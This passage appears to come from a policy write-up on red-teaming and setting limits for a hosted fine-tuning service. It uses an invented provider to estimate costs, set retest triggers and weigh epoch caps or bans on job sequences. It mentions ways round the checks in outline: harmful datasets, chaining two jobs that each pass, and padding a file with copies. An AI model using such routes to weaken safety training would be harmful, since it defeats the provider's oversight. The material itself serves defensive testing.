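| Base model without refusals | 3 | $360 |
| Biology search | 180 | $21,600 |
| Hacking testers | up to 200 | $24,000 |
| Retraining borderline models | up to 60 | $7,200 |
| Total | up to 443 | $53,160 |

Paying the testers $1,000 a day adds $80,000, which brings the total to about $133,000, or $22 per deployed model. Running the test questions and hiring biology experts would cost extra.

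### When to test again

A provider doesn't have to repeat the whole plan after every change. If it widens a limit, the jobs it permitted before are still there, so

new maximum = the larger of the old maximum and the worst newly permitted job

Only the new jobs need a search, including new sequences that contain them. The table gives triggers for the invented service.

| Trigger | What the provider repeats |
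|---|---|
| New base model | The whole plan, starting the search with the old model's worst jobs; the customer sample follows once enough customers have deployed models |
| Epoch cap raised from 5 to 10 | 3 worst datasets × 5 learning rates × 2 numbers of epochs = 30 jobs, plus 10 sequences |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning added | A new search of about 180 jobs that varies the graders, and a new exercise for the testers |
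| Changed data screen, release check or filter | 40 stored harmful datasets and 40 harmless ones, plus the testers' successful attacks |
| New published attack or agent software | 20 to 40 jobs using the new method |
| Any type of job gains 10 percentage points in share, or a year passes | A new sample of 500 customers |

The trigger for outside discoveries follows the UK AI Security Institute's view that new agent frameworks and new ways around safeguards can affect a model's capabilities.

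The provider also needs a deadline for responding. Clymer and colleagues assume that a developer can fix a problem or restrict access within a month. In their example simulation, a method appeared that defeated all the safeguards, but risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to use the method. They caution that a month would be too long if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. That could be true of hacking, so the invented provider should be able to suspend new jobs immediately while it retests.

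### Narrowing a limit instead

A provider can also forbid jobs that it hasn't tested. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from GovAI, discusses requiring the original developers to restrict modifications, since regulating every company that modifies a model could be impractical and hold back innovation. NIST's draft advises developers to consider when fine-tuning through a hosted service is appropriate.

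Tightening a limit on fine-tuning lowers the worst case only if the jobs it still permits are less harmful than the ones it rules out. Withdrawing a highly capable base model usually lowers the worst case, but requiring a minimum dataset size usually doesn't, because an attacker can pad the file with copies.

Some limits help only when combined with other defenses, and the result can vary by model. When Hossain and colleagues tested a weakened attack, tuning the Booster defense worked well for Qwen3-8B but lowered the harm score of the Llama-3-8B base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A provider would have to test that combination on its own model before relying on it.

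Narrowing the limits can also be reasonable when nobody knows whether the forbidden jobs are harmful. Suppose three of the 2,000 customers want more than 5 epochs. Keeping the cap doesn't affect the others and saves the provider a $6,000 retest. If 200 customers want more, the retest costs $30 for each of them, and refusing to run it would be hard to defend. Some of them would end up with worse models under the cap, since repeated training can keep improving a model's reasoning well beyond 5 epochs.

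A provider may be able to restrict what training does to the model without restricting customers' settings. It could add refusals to customers' data or use Safe LoRA, which changes an adapter's updates so that they interfere less with the model's safety training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the results promising. Such measures could preserve more useful jobs than a strict cap, but the provider would also have to test them against hostile data.

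To justify a narrower limit, a provider should record which harmful jobs the limit removes, the worst substitute the provider could find among the remaining jobs, and how many customers lose something they use. Suppose one of the four hacking testers succeeds on the ninth day by running two jobs in sequence that each pass the checks. The provider considers banning sequences and finds that 120 customers use them. It keeps sequences for the 100 who pass vetting, and the other 20 lose them.

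The four testers then try again without sequences, and none succeeds within 20 days. That supports the new limit, but four failures are weak evidence. If each tester had a 50% chance of success, all four would fail about 6% of the time. The provider could follow Clymer and colleagues' advice to keep testers working while the service is open, for example by paying outsiders who get past the checks. If someone does so with a single job, banning sequences has only delayed attackers, and the provider should reconsider whether the 20 customers need to go without sequences.
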